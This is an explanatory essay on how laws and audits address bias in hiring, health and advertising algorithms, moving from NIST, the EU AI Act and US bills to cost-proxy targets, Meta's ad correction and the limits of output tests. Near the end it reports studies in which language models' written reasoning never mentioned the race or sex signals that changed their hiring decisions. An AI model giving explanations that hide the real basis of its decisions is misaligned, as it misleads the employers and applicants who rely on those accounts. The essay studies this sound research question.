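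The sales company's decision to treat promotion as a sign of good salesmanship arguably belongs in the third category, since it reflects how people thought about the screener's purpose. NIST addresses a similar problem under "valid and reliable", which it calls a necessary condition of trustworthiness. It defines validation as objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. The 1978 Uniform Guidelines tied validation to the impact ratio, but NIST lists validity and fairness as separate characteristics that influence each other. One team could therefore report good selection rates while another reported good predictions of promotion, without either checking whether promotions had been fair.

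NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), so the current text may not last much longer. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a separate profile on critical infrastructure, but it does not appear to have published a revised draft of the framework by early December 2026. It is therefore unclear whether the three categories of bias will remain.

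### The EU's AI Act

In June 2019 the same European experts recommended that the EU consider binding duties for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives, including duties to make them traceable and auditable. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, contains many such duties. Article 10, its main provision on bias, covers providers of high-risk systems, which include most software for screening job applicants. These duties do not apply yet.

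Under Article 10, providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be relevant to the system's intended purpose and sufficiently representative. Article 10 does not specify a selection rate, an impact ratio or a threshold that a system must meet.

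This is mainly a rule about data, and it can miss problems for a different reason than an output test does. Even if the sales company collected records that represent men and women of every background, its screener could still learn to follow the résumé template. But a less noticed requirement in Article 10 comes close to testing the specified objective. Providers' procedures must cover their design choices and their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The developers would have to state their assumption that a promotion within three years indicates good sales work. The Act sets no standard of proof for such an assumption, but a regulator or a works council can challenge it once it is in writing.

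To compare groups, a provider has to know who belongs to them. EU data protection law restricts the use of data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not on sex or age. The AI Act's original Article 10 let providers of high-risk systems use this sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. A 2026 amendment moved the permission into a new Article 4a, and the Commission had proposed extending it to other AI systems. Article 4a permits output tests that might otherwise be illegal, but it does not require them.

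The Act mentions objectives most directly in Article 5, its list of banned practices. One ban covers systems that manipulate people, and another covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Each applies when the system has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The wording is similar to the "purpose or effect" of the UN's 1965 convention on racial discrimination. Because either one is enough, a regulator who can prove the effect does not have to prove the objective. A regulator can also act against a system built to exploit people before it succeeds, if significant harm is reasonably likely. The Act does not specify whose objective counts, which could matter a great deal if a system learned to manipulate people without anyone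 intending it.

Another ban in Article 5 depends on what a system is for. It covers systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, religion or sexual orientation, among other characteristics, regardless of how accurate the systems are.

European legislators used the words "objective, or the effect" in the rule on manipulation but not in Article 10. This may be because the equality directives already cover both kinds of discrimination and still apply to employers who use AI, though the Act does not give this reason.

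### New York City and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires annual audits of hiring software, is much closer to a pure output test. The impact ratios must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, such as Hispanic women, but need not cover age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose screener scores 0.40 can keep using it under Local Law 144 if the employer publishes the figure. Title VII and the city's other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

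The law also requires employers to tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days before using the software, that they will use it and which job qualifications and characteristics it will assess. This gives applicants some information about the specified objective, although a term like "communication skills" is vague.

Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs was exempt, because the city's rules cover only software that plays a dominant part in a decision, for example by counting for more than any other criterion. Employers make that judgment themselves,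 so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

Enforcement has not made things much clearer. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Colorado's broader 2024 statute would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The term covered both unlawful differential treatment and unlawful differential impact, the two American theories of discrimination. A company could meet this duty of care even if its screener still produced a disparity.

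To show reasonable care, a company would have needed a risk management programme and regular impact assessments. Each assessment had to state the system's purpose and describe its data, outputs and evaluation metrics. The statute referred to NIST's framework as one standard for judging a company's programme, so a voluntary list of characteristics would have helped determine whether a company had broken the law.

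None of this took effect. Colorado's legislature first postponed the statute to June 2026. In May 2026 it repealed the general duty to prevent discriminatory results and passed a replacement that mainly requires companies to give the people affected notice, explanations and a chance to contest automated decisions. The state's ordinary discrimination laws remain in force.

### Seventy-five American bills

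Two laws are a poor basis for generalising about American legislators. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025) is a survey of 75 bills from January 2022 to September 2024, of which 62 were state bills and 13 federal. It covers civil matters such as employment, housing and health care, and it includes bills that failed. The Review sorted them by four methods of regulation and matched each with an existing legal idea:

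| Method | What a bill does | Nearest legal idea | Weakness according to the Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Bans a use, such as setting rents by algorithm | Strict liability | Discourages innovation |
| Process | Requires notice, explanations, appeals or human review | Due process | Helps individuals but may leave the general bias in place |
| Input | Forbids certain data, such as race or zip code | Disparate treatment | Proxies can replace the missing data |
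| Output | Requires testing or auditing for different effects on groups | Disparate impact | Often gives unclear instructions and may be unconstitutional |

Regulating outputs was the most common method for dealing with biased AI. Of the 75 bills, the Review counted 44 that expressly addressed AI bias. About 82% of those 44, or about 36 bills, regulated outputs. Excluding bills that mainly set up a commission or working group raises the share to 94%.

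However, 75% of the bills on discrimination, again leaving out the commissions, regulated process as well as outputs. Transparency requirements appeared in 67% and requirements for human involvement in 32%. Only two of all 75 bills restricted inputs.

The output category also covers more than comparisons of selection rates. The Review includes bills that require an impact assessment, such as California's Assembly Bill 331 of 2023, which did not pass. That bill would have required the assessment to state the tool's purpose and analyse its effects on protected groups. A bill like this counts towards the 82% even though it contains something close to a rule about the deployer's purpose.

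Only a few of the bills that require bias audits define what an audit is. One New Jersey bill would have employers calculate an impact ratio by comparing a protected class with a "control class", but does not define the term. As the Review describes it, the bill also defines the selection rate as the ratio of favourable to unfavourable decisions. Taken literally, that definition gives a screener that passes 60 of 100 men a selection rate of 1.5 instead of 60%.

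The bills differ even more in what should happen after a test. Many would only require the company to disclose its results, more often to an agency or state official than to the public. A few would have stronger consequences. Another New Jersey bill would forbid lenders, insurers and health-care providers to use a "discriminatory" system, meaning one that selects members of a protected class at a disproportionate rate. The definition makes no exception for disparities a company can justify, so on its face even an accurate lending model would be illegal if it approved one group at a disproportionate rate. Output tests this strict are unusual.

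Illinois legislators moved a bill on employers' use of AI from restricting inputs toward testing outputs. As introduced in 2023, the bill would have stopped employers from using AI to consider an applicant's race, or zip code as a proxy for race, when rejecting someone. The version that passed in August 2024 instead forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, though it still bans using zip codes as a proxy.

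Output rules face a legal problem in the United States, because a court following *Ricci* might object to a company changing its screener after an audit. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* suggests that testing software before use should be safe, because the Supreme Court said in *Ricci* that an employer may consider fairness to every race while designing a test. The paper suggests that changes after use should also be safe if they apply only to future applicants, since those applicants have not relied on the old system. Both readings are plausible, but the paper was published before the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 2026, and courts have yet to settle the matter.

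### Why legislators chose outputs

Bills seldom include the reasons for the method they use, and the Review surveyed the texts of bills, not the debates over them. Explanations for the popularity of output rules are therefore inferences.

A common explanation for testing outputs is that software has no intent a court could identify. It is also hard to say whose intent would count. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* lists as candidates the people whose past decisions are in the training data, the developers who choose the data and test the system, and the users. It adds that a product may combine components from different suppliers every time it runs. These difficulties are a good reason not to rely on intent alone, but a weaker reason to leave it out, because the employer who buys a screening tool still has intentions. Texas, for instance, based the discrimination provision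 of its 2025 AI statute on intent.

This explanation also fits Europe poorly, because direct discrimination there does not depend on motive. European legislators could therefore regulate the grounds for a machine's decisions without having to find intent.

The opacity of AI systems seems a stronger explanation. The Review argues that detecting bias in an AI system is difficult, if not impossible, without examining its outputs, and that people who look inside often cannot work out why it made a decision. Companies may also refuse to share training data, treating it as something like a trade secret. Removing race from the data does not help much, because proxies remain. It can even make racial disparities worse, according to an argument by Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie that the Review cites. A company with a "race-blind" system can then claim that race could not have affected the result. If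 rules on inputs fail in these ways, it makes sense to check outputs instead.

Outputs are also easier to observe than motives, though New York's experience suggests that this advantage is limited. An employer can count its own interviews and rejections, but an outsider can do so only if the employer collects data on applicants' sex and race, admits that the law applies to it and publishes the figures.

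American bills probably test outputs mainly because disparate impact doctrine already existed. Writing new law is hard, and this doctrine came with a vocabulary, a calculation and decades of practice. "Selection rate" and "impact ratio" were already standard terms in employment law when New York and New Jersey used them for AI.

The Review goes further, describing AI as a "blank slate" on which legislators could design the discrimination law they wanted. It infers from the popularity of output rules that legislators thought unintended disparities deserved correction, and argues that the same standard should apply to human decisions. Many sponsors may have held that view of disparities. But the Review also says that most of the methods fit AI into existing legal frameworks, which doesn't sound like a blank slate, and a sponsor may use familiar wording simply because it is familiar. The comparison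 with process rules is not decisive either, since three-quarters of the non-commission bills on discrimination also included process rules. Because the survey includes failed bills, it is better evidence of what sponsors proposed than of what legislatures wanted.

None of these reasons explains why most of the rules require so little about the specified objective. Opacity makes it hard to find out what a screener has learned, but not what its developers trained it to predict. A legislature that required a bias audit could also have required the auditor to report that target and the evidence for it. The trade-secret objection has some merit here, although naming a target reveals much less than disclosing the training data would. Article 10 of the AI Act and Colorado's repealed statute included some requirements of this kind, but New York's audit does not cover the target at all.

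## When the specified objective is the fault

An audit that does not examine the target can miss a serious fault. The best-documented example is a commercial risk score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. Yet the score predicted the developers' target about equally well for both groups.

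### Cost as a stand-in for need

The score helped hospitals fill "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million people a year in the United States. The software used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and one above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

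Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, diagnoses and laboratory results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Outsiders seldom know the developers' target, but they knew that this one was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

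A calibrated score means the same thing for both groups. The researchers found that this score was roughly calibrated for the next year's costs but not for the number of chronic conditions. At the median score, the next year's costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

The two results are compatible because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor patients' difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Suppose that each chronic condition adds $2,000 to a white patient's annual costs, and that a Black patient with the same conditions costs $1,800 less in total. Better prediction would not help, because even a perfect predictor of cost would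 give the same score to white patients with four conditions and Black patients with an average of 4.9, since both groups would cost an average of $8,000.

### Which checks would have found the fault

Most of the usual checks would have missed it. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so their selection rate was about 1.6 times that of white patients. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have calculated an impact ratio of 0.63 for white patients and might have concluded that the score was biased against them.

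| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Race among the inputs | Absent |
| Selection rates at the automatic threshold | Black patients selected about 1.6 times as often |
| Later costs at the same score | Nearly equal |
| Illness at the same score | Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions at the threshold |

The check that found the fault was also an output test, since it needed only the scores and some facts about the patients. It worked because the researchers started from the programme's stated purpose of managing complex health needs, and so compared the scores with patients' health. A routine audit would probably have compared them with costs, as the Society of Actuaries had done when it evaluated ten of the most widely used tools, including this one.

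The developers had a reasonable defence, which Obermeyer and colleagues partly accept. The programme was meant to save money as well as help patients, and sick people do tend to cost more. If a hospital only wants to save money, a cost target matches its purpose, and critics should object to the purpose. But total cost is a doubtful target even then, because these programmes save money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on things like primary care. Such a hospital would do better to look for patients whose emergencies it could prevent.

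The new measure is also flawed, because it counts a chronic condition only after a doctor has diagnosed it. Patients who rarely see a doctor may therefore look healthier than they are. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

### What happened when the target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on patients in two ways. First, they simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on hindsight, because it used illnesses that the patients turned out to have.

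They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
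| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models were fairly similar in how well they found costly or sick patients, and a developer could have defended any of them. But the choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group most likely to get help.

Doctors' judgment made much less difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had enrolled the same number of people at each score level but picked them at random, the share would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have raised it to 26.9%.

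The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and got the same result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the data, the predictors and the training process, but replaced the cost target with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

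Software can help people compare targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity and tests it on the same problem, with the same three candidate targets. It reports that a sample of only 1,024 patient records was enough to identify the least biased target. Somebody still has to suggest the candidates, however, and a company that had considered only cost would have had nothing to compare it with.

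### The argument that algorithms make discrimination easier to prove

The health study is good evidence for Kleinberg and colleagues' claim that, in a case about discrimination by software, a court that can see the developer's records need not guess what the software was meant to predict. The developer has to specify this to train the program. In an ordinary hiring case, the court has to work out why a manager preferred one applicant to another, and the manager may lie or may not know the reason. Sendhil Mullainathan was an author of both papers.

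Their argument has four steps:

1. A disparity can come from the choice of target, the choice of predictors, the training procedure (including which past cases it uses), or real differences between the groups.
2. The first three are human choices, and a company can keep a record of them.
3. Once those choices are fixed, the screener follows mechanically and adds no further bias of its own.
4. A court can therefore trace the disparity to a particular choice and ask whether that choice was reasonable.

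Kleinberg and colleagues do not think this happens automatically. They want the law to require companies to store their training data and algorithms for inspection, and they warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

Even a target that sounds objective may need inspection. For example, a data-entry firm could measure output by the amount of data entered or by hours at work. Hours may favour men, because women do more of the childcare. An employer that wanted fewer women could choose hours for that reason, while another might choose them just because the payroll system records them.

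They are most worried about targets that are themselves human judgments, such as past hiring decisions or managers' ratings. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool seems to have had this problem. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had trained an experimental tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made it neutral towards those terms but could not be sure it would not find other ways to discriminate, and Amazon disbanded the team. Reuters did not describe the exact target, but if the tool was learning to find people like those Amazon had hired before, removing particular words would not have changed its target.

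Being able to read the target is very useful but not sufficient. Anyone who saw "total medical spending" in the developers' documents might well have accepted it, as most of the industry did. Obermeyer and colleagues needed medical records and access to the score itself to show what was wrong with it, and companies normally keep such software confidential.

### Language models

Suppose the sales company replaces its purpose-built screener with a general-purpose language model and asks it to rate each résumé from 1 to 10. Kleinberg and colleagues limited their argument to software that developers train to predict a particular outcome, and said other kinds would need a separate analysis. Their premises apply only partly to a language model.

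The premise about the target fails. A language model's first target is the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. If the text has *T* such pieces, *w₁* to *w_T*, the training program minimises:

average penalty = −(1/T) · Σ log P( wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁ )

A court can read the model's original objective, next-word prediction, along with the records of later training on highly rated answers, and still learn nothing about what the model treats as a sign of a good salesperson. It can't sensibly ask whether next-word prediction was a reasonable measure of sales ability, since nobody chose it for that. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to state what the system is "designed to optimise for", but a truthful answer could be no use to a rejected applicant.

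The employer's instruction is a partial substitute for a specified objective. If the company tells the model to favour people who live nearby, a court can read that instruction and ask the company to justify it. But an instruction like "rate this applicant for a sales job" leaves the standard to the model. The model can explain its rating, but the explanation is another output and may not describe how the model arrived at the rating.

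Tracing a disparity to a human choice is also much harder with a language model. The model is still, in principle, the result of its data and training procedure, but the relevant choices are spread over an enormous body of text and several rounds of training, mostly at a company the employer doesn't control. Retraining is a practical way to check a simple screener, but few outsiders could afford to retrain a language model. Even if one did and the new model predicted text better, it would not necessarily assess salespeople better.

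The premise about experiments is the best supported. An auditor can change the name on a résumé and have the model rate it again thousands of times, which is impossible with a human recruiter. But the employer must record the exact model version and instructions, because a supplier may update or withdraw the model. These experiments show how particular changes affect the ratings, but they don't reveal a written objective that a court could assess.

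An employer can create a target to examine by training the model further on the employer's own sales records, although the model would still retain what it had already learned. Without such records, the employer can rewrite its instructions to the model or adjust the ratings, but it can't replace the target.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, trains its own software and could have changed the target. It adjusted the results instead. In June 2022 the US government sued the company under the Fair Housing Act. The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2022) objected to three practices:

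- Meta had let housing advertisers exclude people by sex or through categories such as "Moms of grade school kids".
- One of its tools found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, partly by using protected characteristics.
- Its algorithms decided who within an advertiser's chosen audience actually saw an advertisement.

The Justice Department alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The parties settled at once, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

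Meta had already tried removing inputs from the second tool, including users' sex. According to the complaint, when an advertiser supplied a list of men, the original version delivered the advertisement to an audience that was 99% male. Without those inputs, the audience was still more than 95% male. The settlement required Meta to stop using the tool for housing advertisements.

The third practice depended on the target. According to the complaint, Meta designed its delivery algorithms to predict which users were most likely to click on or otherwise interact with an advertisement. If men click on a certain housing advertisement more often than women do, an accurate predictor will steer it towards men, just as an accurate predictor of cost steered care towards white patients. Kleinberg and colleagues excluded online advertising from their argument because such systems retrain constantly and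 companies may not store each version. That would make Meta's training hard to rerun, but the government could still identify the target.

The settlement left the click predictions in place and required Meta to build what became the Variance Reduction System. Whenever there is space for an advertisement on a user's screen, Meta holds an automatic auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for each advertisement's total value. With the new system's multiplier *m* added, it becomes:

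total value = m × advertiser's bid × predicted action rate + quality score

Suppose a landlord bids $10 per click, leaving aside the quality score. Meta's software predicts a 2% chance that a certain man will click and a 1% chance that a certain woman will, so the advertisement is worth 20 cents in his auction and 10 cents in hers. If the best rival advertisement is worth 15 cents in both, only the man sees the landlord's. If the landlord's advertisement has reached too few women so far, the new system might set *m* to 1.6 in her auction. The advertisement is then worth 16 cents there and wins, although her predicted chance of clicking is still 1%.

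Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta built the system. It chooses whether to raise the bid based on a numerical summary of the user and a measure of which groups the advertisement has under-served. It does not receive an individual user's sex or race. Meta estimates the racial make-up of audiences from surnames and zip codes. Timmaraju and colleagues, who worked at Meta, classify the system as post-processing, meaning that it changes a model's results and not its training.

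Meta's success depends on a single statistic:

variance = ½ × Σ | group's share of deliveries − group's share of the eligible audience |

The eligible shares are weighted by how many advertisements of any kind people in each group have recently seen. If women have half of the eligible share but receive 40% of the deliveries, the variance is 10%. In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that Meta would have to keep variance by sex to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing advertisements, and variance by estimated race to 10% or less for 81.0%. This requirement is an output test with a pass mark, which most American bills on AI lack.

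By that standard, the system works. Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads, labelling one ad in each pair as housing so that the system would apply to it. In the 18 pairs that tested race, variance was always above 10% without the system and always below 10% with it.

But the system also reduced the number of people who saw the advertisements by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each thousand people by 12%. In four of six comparisons using an advertisement for a hair product, both groups saw it less often than before. The experiments had budgets of only $20 per advertisement, so the averages are rough. Imana and colleagues also tested a correction based on splitting the budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost. The losses therefore seem to come from Meta's design rather than from correcting results in general.

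The statistic can also make delivery look more equal than it is. It counts deliveries, not people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. It also gives every advertisement the same weight. Using a sample of political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that a company could exempt the largest 19% of advertisements and leave 79% of all deliveries uncorrected. They do not claim that Meta does this.

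### What a correction leaves in place

There is a good case for correcting results when nobody can name a better target. The health researchers could predict illness instead of cost, but it is unclear what Meta should predict instead of clicks. Predicting who will rent a home would probably reproduce existing segregation. Meta could have stopped using predictions for housing advertisements and shown the advertisements to eligible people at random, though advertisers would presumably have got fewer clicks. A woman who sees a flat she would otherwise have missed also benefits from the correction, whatever the software was trained to predict.

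The correction works only for groups that somebody measures. The government's complaint covered religion, disability and family status as well as race and sex, but the Variance Reduction System adjusts only for sex and estimated race. If parents of young children click on an advertisement less often, the delivery system can still show it to them less, even when the numbers for men and women look fine.

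The old target still determines the ranking within each group. Suppose the hospital had kept its cost score and added points for Black patients until enough of them qualified. More Black patients would have received care, but the hospital would have chosen those with the highest expected bills. Someone who was seriously ill but seldom saw a doctor could still have missed out, and so could a white patient who was too poor to travel to appointments. Changing the target to illness helps both patients to the extent that their illnesses are on record. It also avoids adding points for race, which would be legally risky in the United States.

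A correction also has to keep running. Meta's system has to repeatedly measure each advertisement's audience and adjust the bids, because the click predictions continue to favour the people most likely to click. Court oversight of the settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. If Meta switches the system off, the old disparities will probably return.

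## What passing a test shows about untested conditions

With the hospital's risk score and Meta's housing advertisements, somebody eventually noticed a disparity. Suppose instead that an auditor runs the sales company's screener on thousands of applications and finds nothing wrong. The company would like to conclude that the screener is fit for use, and its argument has three premises:

1. *Acceptable results.* The screener's outputs in the test were acceptable.
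2. *Resemblance.* The applications, instructions and settings in the test resemble those of real use.
3. *Stability.* Neither the screener nor the way people use it will change in a way that matters.

If all three are true, the screener's outputs will probably be acceptable in use as well. But the audit supports only the premise about results. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, treat an audit as a statistical test of whether the gap between two groups is within a regulator's tolerance. They say the verdict applies only to the pool of cases the auditor draws from. If the pool is last year's applicants, the company can't tell from statistics whether this year's will be similar.

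Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN*, a study of medical audits on synthetic data, that a clean result can mean that there is no disparity, that the auditor examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small for the test to detect one. The printed output looks the same in each case.

The company might want to go further and conclude that its screener is looking for the right thing. That does not follow even if all three premises are true, because screeners with different objectives can give the same output for every application in the test. Let *O₁* be the objective of finding people who can sell, *O₂* the objective of finding people who used a certain résumé template, and *D* the test results. By Bayes' rule:

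P(O₁ | D) / P(O₂ | D) = [ P(D | O₁) / P(D | O₂) ] × [ P(O₁) / P(O₂) ]

If both objectives would have produced exactly these results, the fraction in the first brackets is 1, and the test does not change the odds between them, however large the test is. An auditor who thought the template explanation twice as likely before the test should still think so after 10,000 clean results.

The company could reply that it doesn't care what the screener selects for as long as the right people get interviews. This is fair if conditions never change, because a screener that follows the template but always picks the people a sound screener would have picked harms nobody. So how much the objective matters depends on how often real use differs from the test, and on what happens when it does.

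### How much a clean result can prove

Suppose that the screener makes an error in a share *p* of real cases and that the auditor can recognise an error. If the auditor tests *n* cases drawn at random from real use, the chance of seeing no errors at all is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

An auditor who sees no errors in *n* independent trials can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate *p* for which the chance of seeing none, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is below 5%. The highest rate not ruled out is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n* this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3. So 300 trials without an error show that the error rate is probably below 1%, and 3,000 show that it is probably below 0.1%.

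Large tests are very informative when the cases are representative. If a screener errs in 2% of real cases, the chance that 3,000 representative trials would show no errors is 0.98³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁷. If a screener passes a test of that size without error and then errs in 2% of real cases, the most likely explanation is that the test left out the kind of case that goes wrong, although the screener may have changed or the auditor may have failed to recognise the errors.

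Running more trials of the same kind would not have helped. If *q* is the share of real use that the test does not cover, then:

error rate in use = (1 − q) × error rate in tested conditions + q × error rate in untested conditions

The 3,000 clean trials limit the middle term to about 0.1% but do not limit the last term. If *q* is 2%, the error rate in use could be anywhere from zero to about 2.1%.

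The number of trials can also be misleading. Rating one résumé under 3,000 different names tests the effect of names thoroughly but shows very little about other résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested 24,024 pairs from 6,006 job postings and accounted for the four pairs that shared each posting. But it used the same instructions every time and asked for a one-word answer, so the large number of pairs doesn't show what would happen under different instructions.

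An average can also hide errors that occur during the test. Suppose a screener selects 40% of men and 40% of women, except in 2% of the women's cases, where it selects nobody. The women's rate is then 0.98 × 40% = 39.2%, and the impact ratio is 0.98. The screener passes the four-fifths rule, and would still pass if it selected nobody in 19% of the women's cases. A significance test would not do much better, since *z* would not reach 1.96 until about 29,000 men and 29,000 women had applied.

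Something like this may happen with language models that summarise résumés for another model to judge. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, analysed nearly a million such summaries and found that an applicant's name hardly affected the facts in them but subtly affected the evaluative language, mostly at the extremes. In their hiring simulation, this made decisions less stable in both directions instead of consistently hurting one group, and they warn that conventional audits might miss it.

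### Why algorithms are easier to test than people

Kim and Eisler (2026) give the best defence of output tests in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*. It starts from the fact that an auditor can rerun software but not a hiring manager's decision. They argue that disparate impact law suits algorithms better than it suits the human decision-makers it was designed for, although many scholars think that algorithms make discrimination law harder to enforce. They give three reasons for their view.

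- *Consistency.* An algorithm applies the same criteria to every applicant, whereas a manager may rate two identical résumés differently depending on mood or the time of day. Language models include some randomness, but Kim and Eisler argue that the overall pattern stays stable enough to test.
- *Replicability.* A claimant's expert can rerun the algorithm with altered inputs, and can also try out a less discriminatory version and measure the difference.
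- *Flatness.* An algorithm is one process with fixed weights. A manager's decision mixes stated criteria, unconscious bias, office culture and much else, and it is very hard to tell which of these caused a disparity.

These properties help plaintiffs identify a particular practice that causes the disparity, a legal requirement that has defeated many claims. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that letting thousands of managers use their own discretion was not a sufficiently uniform practice. By contrast, the federal court hearing the case against Workday has described the company's screening system as a "unified policy".

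Kim and Eisler also answer the complaint that AI models are black boxes by arguing that human minds are too, and that a claimant's initial case depends only on results. Opacity may even hurt the employer, who has to show that the screener is job related and will struggle to do so if its own engineers can't explain the scores.

This account of how to prove discrimination is largely convincing. Kim and Eisler concede that few claimants have won such cases. They attribute this to a lack of data, since rejected applicants seldom know which software rejected them or how others fared. They also limit their argument to disparities between protected groups, which leaves out faults like the résumé template.

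Proving that a screener discriminates is much easier than proving that it doesn't. A claimant needs only one realistic set of applications on which the screener produces a disparity, while an employer who says the screener is acceptable is making a claim about all the conditions in which it will be used. Even if the screener always treats the same input the same way, we can't infer from that how it will treat a different input. With a language model, the input is the whole prompt, including the employer's instructions.

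### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, examined what happens when other parts of the prompt change. They began with two established tests in which a language model decides whether to interview an applicant, and only the signals of race or sex vary. They told the models not to discriminate, using four wordings and averaging the results. In these simple tests, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero.

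Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In some prompts they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. For commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the results by race were:

| Prompt | Gap in interview rates |
|---|---|
| Simple test, yes-or-no answer | Near zero |
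| With Meta's company details, yes-or-no answer | 6 to 9 percentage points |
| With Meta's company details, reasoning before the answer | None measurable |
| The same, with the "top 10%" instruction | The gap returns |

The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 points to 11, and some combinations of model, added details and anti-bias wording produced gaps of up to 15. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was responsible, but the gap was about as large after they removed it. Title VII also protects white and male applicants, so a gap in this direction is not harmless. An 11-point gap breaks the four-fifths rule if the rates are 39% and 50%, a ratio of 0.78, but not if they are 79% and 90%, a ratio of 0.88.

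Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the race or sex signal had reversed one model's decision, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. The omission need not have been deliberate, because plausible reasons for rejecting a résumé are easy to produce, whatever led to the decision.

Changing the model's internal calculations did help. Karvonen and Marks used a simple synthetic dataset to find the directions along which those calculations differed by race and sex, then set the values along those directions to a neutral midpoint. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every scenario they tried, but this result, too, covers only those scenarios.

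Their prompts were more realistic than earlier ones but still lacked detailed job descriptions, and developers have since replaced the models. Newer models may well show less bias linked to applicants' names. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and 14 kinds of job and found little or no such bias. They also found that when a model had to choose between two résumés, its choice depended on which came first.

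A test that differs from real use can also make a model look biased when it isn't. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports 41,717 comparisons in which language models judged pairs of résumés. Forcing the models to pick a winner produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would be a very poor result for an employer, but the ratio came from the format and the order of the résumés, not from bias. The format does not affect every measure equally. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), 18 models departed further from the ideal result when they scored and shortlisted applicants than when they compared applicants directly, but the average disparity between demographic groups was about the same.

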